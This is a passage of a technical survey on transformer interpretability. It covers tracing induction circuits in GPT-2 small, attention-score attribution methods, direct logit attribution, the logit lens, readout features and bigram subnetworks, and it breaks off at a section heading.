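Feature p is active at the position that attends, and feature q at the position it attends to. The following numbers are invented. Two features are active on each side, with their activations in brackets, and each cell is one pair's contribution to the score:

| At the second "Web" | "Preceded by Web" (4) | "M" (6) |
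|---|---|---|
| "Web" (5) | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Computing terms (2) | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The score is 3.9, and nearly all of it comes from one pair, "Web" in the query and "preceded by Web" in the key. Removing either one would lower the score by the same 4.0, so dividing the credit between them makes no sense.

Real attention scores have far more terms. Across all of Ge and colleagues' dictionaries before layer 5, the average numbers of active features add up to about 560 per position, so one score has more than 300,000 feature pairs. An analyst can read only the largest pairs. In the WebM text, most of these combined a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a "preceded by Web" feature at the first "M".

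The "preceded by Web" features need an explanation too, and the same two steps supply it. Their activation came mainly through L2H2, which copied information from the first "Web". L2H2 attended to the previous token because of a group of features in the layer-0 attention output that collect information from the position vectors. The complete trace is:

| Position | Features | Meaning | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
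| First "M" | L2A.14876, L2A.17608 | The previous token is "Web" | Key for L5H1, written mainly by L2H2 |
| First "M" | L0M.88 and seven others | This token is "M" or a capital letter | The information that L5H1 copies |
| Second "Web" | L0M.1270, L1M.23399 | This token is "Web" | Query for L5H1 |
| Second "Web" | Induction feature | A capital letter comes next | Raises the logit of "M" |

This is the standard circuit, with K-composition between L2H2 and L5H1. Beyond identifying the two heads, the trace shows that the "Web" features in the query come from the transcoders in layers 0 and 1, so the MLP layers had already processed the current token before L5H1 used it. The causal scrubbing results also suggested this.

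L5H1 normally needs a match on two tokens, yet the published trace explains its attention by "Web" alone and has no feature for the matching "in". Either the pairs involving "in" were too small to make the list, or the model represents the longer match in a way the list doesn't show. The induction feature is less specific than the "board" feature in GELU-2L. A feature has only one decoder direction, so if this one is used for several capital letters, it raises the same set of logits whichever letter appeared before. The preference for "M" over "K" would then have to come partly from other features.

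### Selecting the important nodes automatically

An analyst can inspect the direct contributions to one feature by hand. A graph that runs from the embeddings to the logits has too many nodes for that, so Ge and colleagues developed a pruning method, hierarchical attribution. It gives every node v a score for its effect on a chosen output t:

attr_v = a_v × ∂a_t/∂a_v

Here a_v is the node's activation, and the derivative measures how much the output changes when a_v changes slightly. This derivative is correct in the paper's pseudo-code, but the wrong way round in its definition and proof, where it is written as the change in the earlier node with respect to the output.

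The usual approach calculates all the scores in one backward pass and then removes every node below a threshold. Hierarchical attribution removes nodes during the backward pass, working from the output towards the leaves. When a node's score falls below the threshold, the method sets that node's gradient to zero, so the scores of earlier nodes exclude effects that pass through the removed node.

Suppose an output has three inputs, P, Q and R, which contribute 4, 0.8 and 0.7, and the threshold is 1. P gets all its activation from leaf X, while Q and R get all of theirs from leaf Y. The usual method gives Y a score of 1.5 and keeps Y, but removes Q and R, the only nodes that connect Y to the output. Hierarchical attribution removes Q and R first, so Y's score falls to zero and only X and P remain. Ge and colleagues compared the methods on 20 sentences at 30 thresholds. Hierarchical attribution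 consistently recovered more of the output logit for the same number of nodes.

They also prove a theorem that makes the result easy to evaluate: the output's activation equals the sum of the leaves' scores.

a_t = Σ attr_v, with v running over the leaves

The proof replaces each active node with the weighted sum of its inputs, then does the same for those inputs, until only leaves remain. In the example, X scores 4 and Y scores 1.5, which add up to the output, 5.5. After pruning, only X remains, so the smaller graph accounts for 73% of the output. Calculating this takes only one forward and one backward pass. The method involves no ablation, so later heads have nothing to compensate for.

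The theorem is exact only under conditions the paper doesn't state. Its formula for a node omits the encoder offsets, which the dictionaries have, so the offsets must count as leaves too. The sum for a pruned graph also assumes that every remaining feature stays active. If a feature has inputs of 3 and −2 and pruning removes the 3, the sum passes on −2, whereas a real ReLU would output zero. The pseudo-code removes every node whose score is below a positive threshold, including all those with negative scores. It would remove the closing-bracket feature above, and the remaining leaves could then add up to more than the original output.

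### The same features in the indirect-object task

Ge and colleagues also applied hierarchical attribution to the "Mary and John" sentences, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had explained with a circuit of 26 heads. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", an induction feature at the second "John" raises the logit of "and", although "and" would be a strange next word. Later heads use this feature to identify the answer, "Mary", as the name after "and". An induction feature can therefore affect the output through later layers as well as by promoting a token directly. When "Mary" comes first, the model uses much the same heads but different features.

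The two papers broadly agree on which heads are involved, except for the previous-token heads. Ge and colleagues list L2H2, L3H2 and L4H1, while the heads usually cited from the earlier study are L2H2 and L4H11. L4H1 may be a misprint for L4H11, but nothing in the paper confirms this. L2H2, the head in the WebM trace, is on both lists. The previous-token test on random tokens would show whether the others are previous-token heads.

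### How far to trust the trace

The WebM trace covers one text, which Ge and colleagues chose because it suited the purpose. They acknowledge that an analysis of particular inputs might not generalise. Their account of this text also uses only attribution. A simple check would be to change the first "Web" to another word and see whether the "preceded by Web" features and the induction feature both switch off.

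Reconstruction error is a bigger concern. The SAEs on attention outputs explain between 69% (layer 3) and 92% (layer 0) of the variance. They explain 83% in layer 2 and 82% in layer 5, the layers that matter most here. The transcoders explain between 73% and 94%. Ge and colleagues leave the errors out of the graph because nobody can interpret them, though they note that the errors tend to help the model's performance. Some of what L5H1 copied may therefore be missing from the graph. They also removed features that were active less than once in a million tokens, which they considered too specific to be useful. Many induction features are specific to one token, so this rule could remove some of them.

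The trace also describes a version of GPT-2 small with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so a sum that is exact for that version does not exactly describe the original model.

The last limit is that the trace treats attention as fixed. Splitting the attention score addresses this only for heads the analyst has already picked out, and it doesn't fully explain the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of other positions. Two later methods address different parts of this problem.

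### QK attributions in Claude Haiku 3.5

Researchers at Anthropic found the same gap when studying a much larger model. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts "Sally". Their graph for this prediction, built with fixed attention, had a strong connection from a "Sally" feature at the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit. The graph showed that the model predicted "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it had attended there.

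Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled the gap with QK attributions, which are the same split into feature pairs, and added a way to find the heads worth splitting. For every connection in the graph, they calculate how much each head carried. For a source feature s and a target feature t, head h's share, which they call its head loading, is

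f_s f_t a_ts^h (d_t · W_OV^h d_s)

This works only if no connection passes through more than one attention layer. Otherwise, the information could have travelled through any sequence of heads. Four layers with 12 heads each allow over 28,000 possible routes, because information can also skip a layer. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connected only features in neighbouring layers. Ge and colleagues used SAEs on the attention outputs, which also solves this problem, but Kamath and colleagues found that errors then built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graph.

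For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carried the information from the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Two kinds of match contributed to their attention scores, one favouring names of any kind and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. These matches are looser than the one in the WebM circuit, which was on the token "Web" itself.

The earlier step, in which some heads copied information from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", was also less exact. It gave "Sally" a feature meaning "the last token was Aunt". L2H2 does the equivalent job in GPT-2 small using position, but in Haiku the attention score came mainly from a match between features for first names and features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues didn't analyse the role of position, which they expect to matter when a text contains several titles and names.

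They then tested the explanation by intervening on the model. In the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, they reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads form their keys, so the information available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is much stronger evidence than the WebM trace provides, because it shows that the original model's prediction depends on the proposed match.

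The intervention needed so many heads because other heads compensated. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the remaining heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

A second text shows that one attention score can combine several separate matches. If "Aunt Mary Sue" appears earlier and the text ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". The token "Mary" matches a feature for "the token after Mary", as in the standard circuit. Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Crossed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. The general preference for names comes partly from a constant offset in the query, which favours name features whatever the current token is.

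The method has several costs:

- The MLP connections are no longer linear. Without transcoders, Kamath and colleagues have to estimate them from gradients, which may hold only for the text under study.
- It still explains scores instead of attention weights. The scores at competing positions are available, but an analyst has to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.
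- Reconstruction errors can block the trace. In a multiple-choice question about the Second World War, they hid the inputs from other positions that would have explained how the model recognised the correct answer.

### Tracing attention without a dictionary

ACC++ avoids dictionaries altogether. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take the directions they need from the head's own weights, using the singular value decomposition of W_QK:

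W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

For a head in GPT-2 small, this gives 64 pairs of directions. Direction u_k reads from the position that attends and v_k from the position it attends to, while σ_k sets how strongly the two interact. Franco and colleagues also split the residual stream into the outputs of the embedding and every earlier head and MLP layer. Each combination of a component and a direction is one candidate signal. A head in layer 5 has 66 earlier components and 64 directions, which gives 4,224 candidates for each of the two positions.

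ACC++ then looks for a small set of signals that the attention depends on:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight.
2. Score each candidate by its effect on the attention weight, averaged as all the attention scores grow from zero to their actual values. This technique is called integrated gradients.
3. Remove the candidates one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and recalculate the attention weight each time.
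4. Stop when the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the attention.

Because steps 2 and 3 use the attention weight itself, they reflect competition between positions. For example, a signal that adds 3 to the score of every position has no effect on attention, while one that adds 3 only to B's position multiplies B's odds against every other position by about 20. Both signals would count as 3 in a list of contributions to B's score, but ACC++ would select only the second.

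Repeating the procedure for each earlier head it finds produces a graph of the whole prediction. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the average graph has 85 nodes and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals use only one direction. Removing these signals changed the model's performance on the task far more than removing random signals did. The tracing uses a single forward pass of the original model, so there is no reconstruction error to leave out.

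This independence makes ACC++ a useful check on Ge and colleagues' results. Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 sentences from the indirect-object task, and GPT-2 small's graphs fell into two clear groups depending on which name came first. L9H9 copied the answer to the output in both groups but received different signals. The main signal marked the answer as the second item in a pair when it was the second name, while the signals were more general cues about sentence structure when it was the first. Ge and colleagues had found nearly the same division using dictionaries and only two example sentences.

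The signals are harder to interpret than features, because no training process encouraged them to be sparse or to have one meaning each. Franco and colleagues had one language model describe each signal and another judge whether the description fitted 20 texts where the signal was strong and 20 random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The standard is fairly low, since a description passes if it fits the strong examples significantly more often than the random ones.

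The threshold is also partly arbitrary. Franco and colleagues stop when the attention weight falls below k/d, where d is the number of tokens in the text and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With 20 tokens and k = 2.5, the threshold is 0.125, which is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly. They chose the range for k based on the typical spread of attention weights in their data, and a lower k produces a larger graph.

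The most serious limitation for tracing induction is that ACC++ doesn't trace back through MLP layers. It can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal but not what caused the layer to write it. In the WebM text, the "Web" features in L5H1's query and the "M" feature the head copied both came from early MLP layers. ACC++ could link L5H1's attention to those layers, but an analyst would still need a transcoder to trace the signals back to the tokens.

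## Calculating what an early feature adds directly to the output logits

Tracing backwards, as in the WebM example, shows what activated a feature. An analyst can also trace forwards to find how the feature affects the prediction. The shortest path, directly from the feature to the output logits, is the easiest to calculate. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector that a feature writes in layer 0 is still one term in the sum that reaches the unembedding after layer 11.

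### The formula

Suppose a feature has activation f and decoder direction d, so it adds f d to the stream at its position. GPT-2's final layer normalisation then transforms the whole stream vector x:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + β

Here σ(x) is the standard deviation of the 768 entries, γ and β are the learned gain and offset for each entry, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If the analyst holds σ at its value on this text, every remaining operation can act on the feature's term alone:

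1. Multiply the decoder direction by the activation.
2. Subtract the mean of the resulting 768 entries from each of them.
3. Divide by σ.
4. Multiply each entry by its gain.
5. Take the dot product with each token's row of the unembedding.
6. Subtract the average of the 50,257 results from each of them.

Only f and σ change from text to text. The rest goes into a fixed logit weight for each token, where w_t is token t's row of W_U:

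ℓ_t = w_t · [γ ⊙ (d − mean(d))]

direct contribution to logit t = (f / σ) (ℓ_t − ℓ̄)

ℓ̄ is the average logit weight over the vocabulary. The offset β doesn't appear because it adds the same amount, w_t · β, to a token's logit on every text, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) points out. No feature is responsible for it.

The vector d must be the one added to the residual stream. For a transcoder, that is the decoder direction itself. For an SAE trained on attention outputs before W_O, it is W_O times the decoder direction. An SAE on the residual stream reconstructs everything that earlier layers have written, so SAEs at layers 3 and 4 reconstruct mostly the same vector, and adding their contributions would count most of it twice.

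Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips step 2 and divides by the root mean square of the entries. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, uses this version. It found that every late MLP layer raised the forbidden word's logit, even when the model avoided the word. Google's Gemma 4 models also apply a tanh function to the logits after the unembedding, so the contributions add up to the value before tanh, not to the final logit.

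TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use, can rewrite a model's weights so that steps 2, 4 and 6 are already built in. The model's probabilities stay the same, but an analyst who multiplies by γ again will get the wrong answer. A good check is to add up the contributions of the embedding and every layer, plus the constant terms, and compare the total with the model's own logit.

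### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. A feature has an activation of 5, and σ is 20. A token's logit weight is 4, and the average over the vocabulary is 0.5. The feature's direct contribution to that token is

(5 / 20) × (4 − 0.5) = +0.875

This multiplies the token's odds against a token of average logit weight by e^0.875, or about 2.4.

The stream usually grows as layers add to it, so its standard deviation just after an early layer may be much smaller. If it were 2, an analyst who used that number would calculate a logit increase of 8.75, which would multiply the odds by about 6,300. This greatly overstates the feature's effect on the real prediction, because the model never applies the unembedding to the early vector.

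Researchers often describe a feature by listing the tokens with the highest logit weights. This list shows the feature's direction but not the size of its contribution, because neither f nor σ affects the order of the tokens. At an activation of 0.1, the list would be the same, but the contribution would be 0.0175 and the odds would change by less than 2%.

The ranking also depends on the lengths of the tokens' rows. *Measuring Affinity* reports that tokens with a low probability of being generated tend to have longer rows. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, reports that function words such as "of" and "the" tend to have shorter rows than average in that model. An obscure token may therefore top a list partly because its row is long, and a common word that the feature also supports may never appear there.

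### Why the scale comes from the actual input

Fixing σ at its real value makes the contributions add up to the real logit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does this because each layer's effect on the logits is then linear and matches the unembedding the model actually performs. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does the same, with a separate σ for each position.

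However, deleting a component would also change σ, so its share of the logit is not the effect of removing it. Suppose a head writes a vector that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream and makes up a tenth of its total length. Ignoring β, if a token's logit is 15, the head's share is 1.5. But deleting the head's vector just before the final normalisation leaves the logit at 15, because the normalisation stretches the shorter vector back to the same length.

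In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from freezing the scale. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, they compared the frozen-scale contribution to the correct token's logit with the exact effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average exact effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

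They then removed the cause of the error by replacing σ in each normalisation layer with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. In the resulting model, the error was exactly zero. Its loss on OpenWebText was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation. The model is therefore convenient for calculating direct effects, but Baroni and colleagues warn that its internals only resemble those of the original GPT-2.

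Their error figure applies to whole heads, and a single feature usually writes a much smaller vector. The feature in the worked example writes a vector of length 5 if its decoder direction has length 1. The centred stream has length 20 × √768, or about 554, so deleting the feature can change σ by at most 0.9%. If the token's logit were 15, rescaling the rest of the logit would shift it by at most about 0.13, while the feature contributes 0.875. The error matters more when a feature's contribution is tiny and the logit is large.

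McGrath and colleagues call the frozen-scale result the direct effect, whereas Baroni and colleagues use that term only for the exact effect of deletion. An analyst should freeze the scale to divide up a logit, but recalculate it to predict what deletion would do, even with all later layers held fixed.

### Why to subtract the vocabulary mean

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a feature with a logit weight of 4 for every token would have no effect on them. In the worked example, the uncentred formula would still give each token a contribution of +1, whereas subtracting the mean gives the correct answer, zero. The documentation for TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer* explains that the unembedding is centred so that an analyst is less likely to be misled by components that add something to every logit.

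Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's 768 entries, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect. TransformerLens's notes, *further comments*, explain that the software can therefore remove this constant part from all the weights that write to the stream. Step 2 deals with this constant, which is different from the constant across the vocabulary in step 6.

Even a centred contribution doesn't determine whether a token's probability rises. If the feature adds 0.875 to one token's logit and 2 to the logit of the token already ranked first, the first token's odds against the second fall by about two thirds. The difference between two tokens' logit weights better explains why a model chose one over the other, since the vocabulary mean cancels. If the weights for "M" and "K" are 4 and 3.8, the example feature raises both logits by much more than the average, but it improves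 the odds of "M" against "K" by only 5%.

### Three routes from one feature

In the WebM text, a feature for the token "M" is active at the first "M". It can affect the logits in at least three ways:

| Route | Prediction it affects | Whose direct contribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the stream to the unembedding | The token after the first "M" | The "M" feature's |
| Into later MLP layers at the same position, which respond by writing something else | The token after the first "M" | The later MLP layers' |
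| Through an induction head to the second "Web" | The token after the second "Web" | The induction head's, or that of later layers that read its output |

The "M" feature contributes directly to the logits only through the straight route, which affects the prediction of what follows "WebM", in this text "support". In induction, the feature supplies information that L5H1 copies to the second "Web". The feature's own direct contribution at the second "Web" is exactly zero, because it wrote nothing at that position. Its direct contributions alone therefore don't show why it matters to the circuit.

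Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, gives a short derivation for one component with output a, leaving out layer normalisation:

logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

R(a) is everything else in the final stream, some of which depends on a. Wendler calls the first term the direct effect and R(a) the indirect effect. The second label is too broad, because most of R(a) might be there without the component. McGrath and colleagues define the indirect effect as the change in the output when an intervention on the component can spread along every path except the direct one. Calculating this change requires rerunning the later layers.

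### Tied embeddings and the layer-0 MLP

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) also describes. This arrangement is called tied embeddings. The model adds a token's row to the residual stream when it reads the token, and uses the same row to score the token as a prediction. Training adjusts each row for both uses at once, as *onóna* (2026) points out in its proposal to loosen this restriction.

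This has a direct consequence for early features. If a feature's decoder direction is token t's own embedding e_t, then its logit weight for t, leaving out the mean subtraction, is

ℓ_t = Σ_k γ_k e_{t,k}²

Every term is positive as long as the gains are positive, so the feature raises t. A feature that records "this token is M" by writing along M's embedding therefore also pushes towards predicting another "M" next. That is seldom a good prediction, and the push may be only a side effect of storing the token's identity where later layers can read it.

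The same problem appears in a transformer with no layers. With one shared matrix W, and without normalisation, the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" is the dot product of their two rows, which is also the logit of "Barack" after "Obama". A token's logit for following itself is the squared length of its row. Such a model can't learn bigram statistics properly, so later components in GPT-2 have to correct for the shared matrix. *Copy Suppression* suggests this need for correction as one of three possible reasons why GPT-2 small has L10H7, a head that lowers the logits of tokens from earlier in the text.

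The layer-0 MLP seems to do much of this early conversion. *Copy Suppression* tested this by subtracting the token embedding from GPT-2 small's stream just after the layer-0 MLP had added its output. On 3,000 documents, the loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers no longer needed the original embedding. Earlier studies of GPT-2 small had also found that when a circuit depends on which token is at a position, the layer-0 MLP's output is often more important than the embedding.

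For this reason, researchers often treat the layer-0 MLP as part of the embedding. *Copy Suppression* defines an "effective embedding" that includes the layer-0 MLP, with attention switched off so that it depends only on the current token. This effective embedding approximates what later heads receive more closely than W_E does, and is a natural replacement for W_E in weight-based tests for induction heads.

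Effective embeddings are still an approximation. When the researchers kept only the part of L10H7's input at important earlier tokens that lay along those tokens' effective embeddings, the head's attention to them fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The fall was 0.06 when they let the token pass through all the layers before L10H7, with every head able to attend only to that token and the start of the text. Later layers therefore keep changing how the model represents a token, even without information from the rest of the text.

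In models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a feature that points along a token's embedding doesn't necessarily raise that token's logit. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's two vectors in several such models and found them largely at right angles. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, but software can make it look as if it has two. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) points out that TransformerLens centres the unembedding and folds the gain into it, but treats the embedding differently. The two matrices then no longer match.

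### The logit lens

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the idea of reading internal vectors through the unembedding, in a method called the logit lens. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the whole residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. In the largest GPT-2 model, the resulting predictions gradually approached the final ones. For example, after "GPT-3, an", some layers predicted "enormous" or "massive", which were wrong but sensible.

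The post also includes a case of copying, in which the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice and the model correctly predicted "plasma" at the second "say". With the lens, "plasma" became the top prediction there only in the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", that token kept an unusually high rank through the layers. Because GPT-2's embeddings are tied, this means that the residual stream still pointed partly along the token's embedding, so an attention head could copy it from there. nostalgebraist suggested that early layers might preserve rare tokens for this purpose, but noted that other tokens in the examples didn't fit this explanation.

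The lens and the direct contribution use almost the same calculation but different scales. The lens is used to show what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, so it divides by the standard deviation of the vector at that layer (the scale of 2 that gave 8.75 in the worked example). A direct contribution is part of the logit the model produces, so it uses the final scale. The lens is also applied to everything in the stream, whereas a direct contribution belongs to one component. In very early layers, the lens often produces nonsense.

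### Sorting features by their logit weights

When researchers apply the logit lens to a single feature, they leave out the activation and the scale, which gives the feature's logit weights. A list of the top ten tokens uses very few of these 50,257 numbers. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, used the whole distribution to sort features from a residual stream SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They calculated three statistics for each feature, where m is the mean of its logit weights:

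s = √(average of (ℓ_t − m)²)

skewness = average of (ℓ_t − m)³ / s³

kurtosis = average of (ℓ_t − m)⁴ / s⁴

The standard deviation s measures the spread. Skewness is positive if the distribution has a long tail of strongly raised tokens, and negative if it has a long tail of strongly lowered ones. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from a few extreme tokens, and is 3 for a normal distribution.

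An invented vocabulary of 1,000 tokens shows how the statistics separate features. Each feature below changes some logits by 1 and leaves the rest at 0:

| What the feature does | Spread | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens | 0.10 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Raises 500 tokens | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowers 200 tokens | 0.40 | −1.5 | 3.3 |

Real distributions are less tidy, but Bloom and Lin found four recognisable types:

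| Type | Statistics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Very high kurtosis, small spread | Raises closing brackets or closing quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skewness, moderate spread | Raises digits, words in capitals or one form of verb |
| Partition | Large spread, low kurtosis | Separates tokens that begin with a space or a capital letter from those that don't |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Lowers a broad set of tokens |

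Bloom and Lin set no exact thresholds between the feature types, didn't count how many features belong to each, and weren't sure that suppression features are distinct from partition features.

They also tested whether a feature raises the logits of a whole category of tokens, with a method biologists use for sets of genes. The analyst lists the categories in advance, ranks all the tokens by logit weight, and checks whether one category is concentrated near the top or bottom. The test showed that feature 89 promotes words in capitals in general, not just the pairs of capital letters after a space that its top tokens suggested.

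The result depends on which token categories are chosen. One feature stood out for raising the logits of common boys' names and not girls' names, but it also raised titles such as "Mr", and the tokens it lowered most were mostly related to women. Bloom and Lin concluded that it was related to gender but wasn't really a feature for names. Another feature raised girls' names and was also active on them, especially on the second piece of a name split by the tokenizer, such as the "ole" in "Carole". With tied embeddings, this could mean that the feature records the name just read and raises similar names as a side effect. The logit weights alone don't show whether the feature does this or predicts that another name will follow.

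### Sparse Readout Prism

A token can also be the wrong unit for describing a contribution. "Bug" has one row in the unembedding whether it means an insect or a software fault, so a high score for "bug" doesn't show which meaning the model's internal vector supports. Words with nearly the same meaning have separate rows, so a list of tokens can hide their shared meaning.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, deal with both problems by training an SAE on the rows of the unembedding instead of on activations. Each row becomes a sum of a few shared directions, which they call readout features:

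w_t = μ + Σ_k z_{t,k} g_k + r_t

Here μ is the average row, g_k is the direction of readout feature k, z_{t,k} is how much token t's row uses it, and r_t is the reconstruction error. If h is the normalised vector that reaches the unembedding, the difference between two tokens' logits is

logit_A − logit_B = Σ_k (z_{A,k} − z_{B,k}) (h · g_k) + h · (r_A − r_B)

Suppose the row for "bug" uses a software feature with weight 3 and an insect feature with weight 2, and the row for "insect" uses only the insect feature, with weight 3. In a text about programming, h might have a dot product of 6 with the software direction and 0.5 with the insect direction. The software feature then adds 18 to the lead of "bug" over "insect", and the insect feature subtracts 0.5. If the two dot products were swapped, "insect" would lead by 4.5.

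In Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, the logit for "bug" was 20.37 higher than the logit for "insect" after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The readout features accounted for 20.43 of this difference and the reconstruction error for −0.06, and the largest contributions came from features for software defects. Other examples are less exact. Over about 8,000 logit differences in six models, the total contribution from the features had the right sign in 93% of cases, with a median error of 10%. It had both the right sign and an error below half the true difference in 76% of cases, compared with 63% for the best simpler method. When two tokens were nearly tied, the features met both criteria in 23% of cases.

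To test whether readout features capture meaning, He and colleagues used them to identify the sense of 20 ambiguous words in new sentences. Eight features per sense gave 90% accuracy in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 96% for a simple classifier that used the whole vector. When the researchers shuffled the sense labels before choosing the features, accuracy fell to 41%.

Readout features can also show that predictions that look different agree. Some newer versions of the logit lens learn from a set of texts how to convert an intermediate vector before unembedding it. Given the same vector from a Chinese question about the capital of the UK, a lens fitted on English texts gave "London", while one fitted on Chinese texts gave the Chinese word for London. The same readout feature contributed most to both scores. The language of the top token therefore depended on the lens, so it is poor evidence of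 the language the model was working in.

In an appendix, He and colleagues combine their method with direct contributions. They used the prompt "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to" and compared "verify" with "assume". In the final layer, features for checking and verification added 3.5 to the lead of "verify", but other features cancelled most of that, leaving a net contribution of 0.7.

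The same split would work for an early feature, because its centred and scaled vector can replace h. An "M" feature might write mainly to a readout feature for single capital letters and only weakly to one for "M" itself. He and colleagues applied the method to layers instead of individual features and didn't test GPT-2, so someone would first have to train a dictionary on GPT-2's unembedding. The result would depend on that dictionary, because two dictionaries can reproduce the same score but divide it differently among features.

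## What early features are found to write to the logits

A token's direct path to the logits can carry only bigram statistics, and the same limit applies to any early feature whose activation depends only on the current token. Such a feature might therefore raise the logits of tokens that usually come next. For example, a feature for "Barack" would raise the logit of "Obama". In GPT-2, tied embeddings can also make an early feature raise the current token's logit. Researchers have found evidence of both effects, along with early neurons that lower the current token's logit and large direct weights that seem to serve no purpose.

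### Bigram subnetworks

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for a small set of parameters that could make bigram predictions on its own. They froze a trained model and multiplied each parameter by an adjustable mask value between 0 and 1. Then they trained only the masks, to minimise

loss = cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model's output) + λ × average mask value

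The second term pushes the masks of unneeded parameters towards 0. During the search, Chang and Bergen gradually sharpened the masks until nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1. They left the embeddings, the unembedding and layer normalisation untouched, so the search covered only the attention and MLP layers.

To check the result, they compared surprisals. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it before it appeared. If a subnetwork's surprisals closely follow those of a bigram model, the two make similar predictions:

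| Model | Parameters kept | Share of the layers' parameters | Subnetwork's correlation with bigrams | Full model's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.90 million | 1.07% | 0.952 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.73 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |
| Pythia 160M | 7.24 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.38 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |

Keeping more parameters helped until the subnetwork had about 10 million, regardless of model size. The first MLP layer contained more of each subnetwork's parameters than any other part of the model, which fits the earlier evidence that GPT-2's layer-0 MLP converts the token embedding into a more useful form.

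The embeddings alone aren't enough for this. When Chang and Bergen emptied all the layers of a retrained GPT-2 small, the correlation was only 0.68. Putting a fitted linear map between the embedding and the unembedding raised it to 0.92. Tied embeddings explain part of the difference, because without a map they give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". They can't explain all of it, because the embeddings alone also did poorly in two Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

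The full models show a similar change in their first layer. For each layer of GPT-2 large, Chang and Bergen fitted one linear map from the residual stream back to the token embeddings and another to the stream's final state, then measured how far each map rotated the vectors. The first layer increased the median rotation back to the embeddings from 0° to 56° and reduced the rotation to the final state from 71° to 46°. The bigram subnetworks reproduced this change far better than random subnetworks of the same size.

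Finding a subnetwork doesn't prove that the trained model uses it, because choosing which parameters to keep is a powerful form of training. In a GPT-2 small with trained embeddings but random layers, the same search reached a correlation of 0.97. Ablation gives better evidence. Removing the bigram subnetwork damaged predictions about as much as removing a slightly larger subnetwork chosen to preserve the model's output. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect. After "This is a sentence that", GPT-2 large without its bigram subnetwork produced only line breaks. The subnetwork alone produced "the best way to be the best to the same time", where each word plausibly follows the one before.

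These parameters are important, but the experiment doesn't measure their direct contribution. Ablating them also disrupts every later layer that depends on them. When most other parameters are zero, the residual stream is probably much smaller, so the final normalisation scales up the first MLP's output.

Chang and Bergen don't claim that full models make bigram predictions in their early layers. The logit lens is unreliable there, and versions of it that learn a linear map could create the predictions they are supposed to detect. The map that scored 0.92 produced bigram predictions from the embeddings alone.

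The bigram subnetwork also changes with training. In Pythia 1B, an estimated 500,000 parameters could reach a correlation of 0.949 after 4,000 steps, but only 0.919 after 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly reuses these parameters for more complex predictions.

### Early neurons that lower the current token

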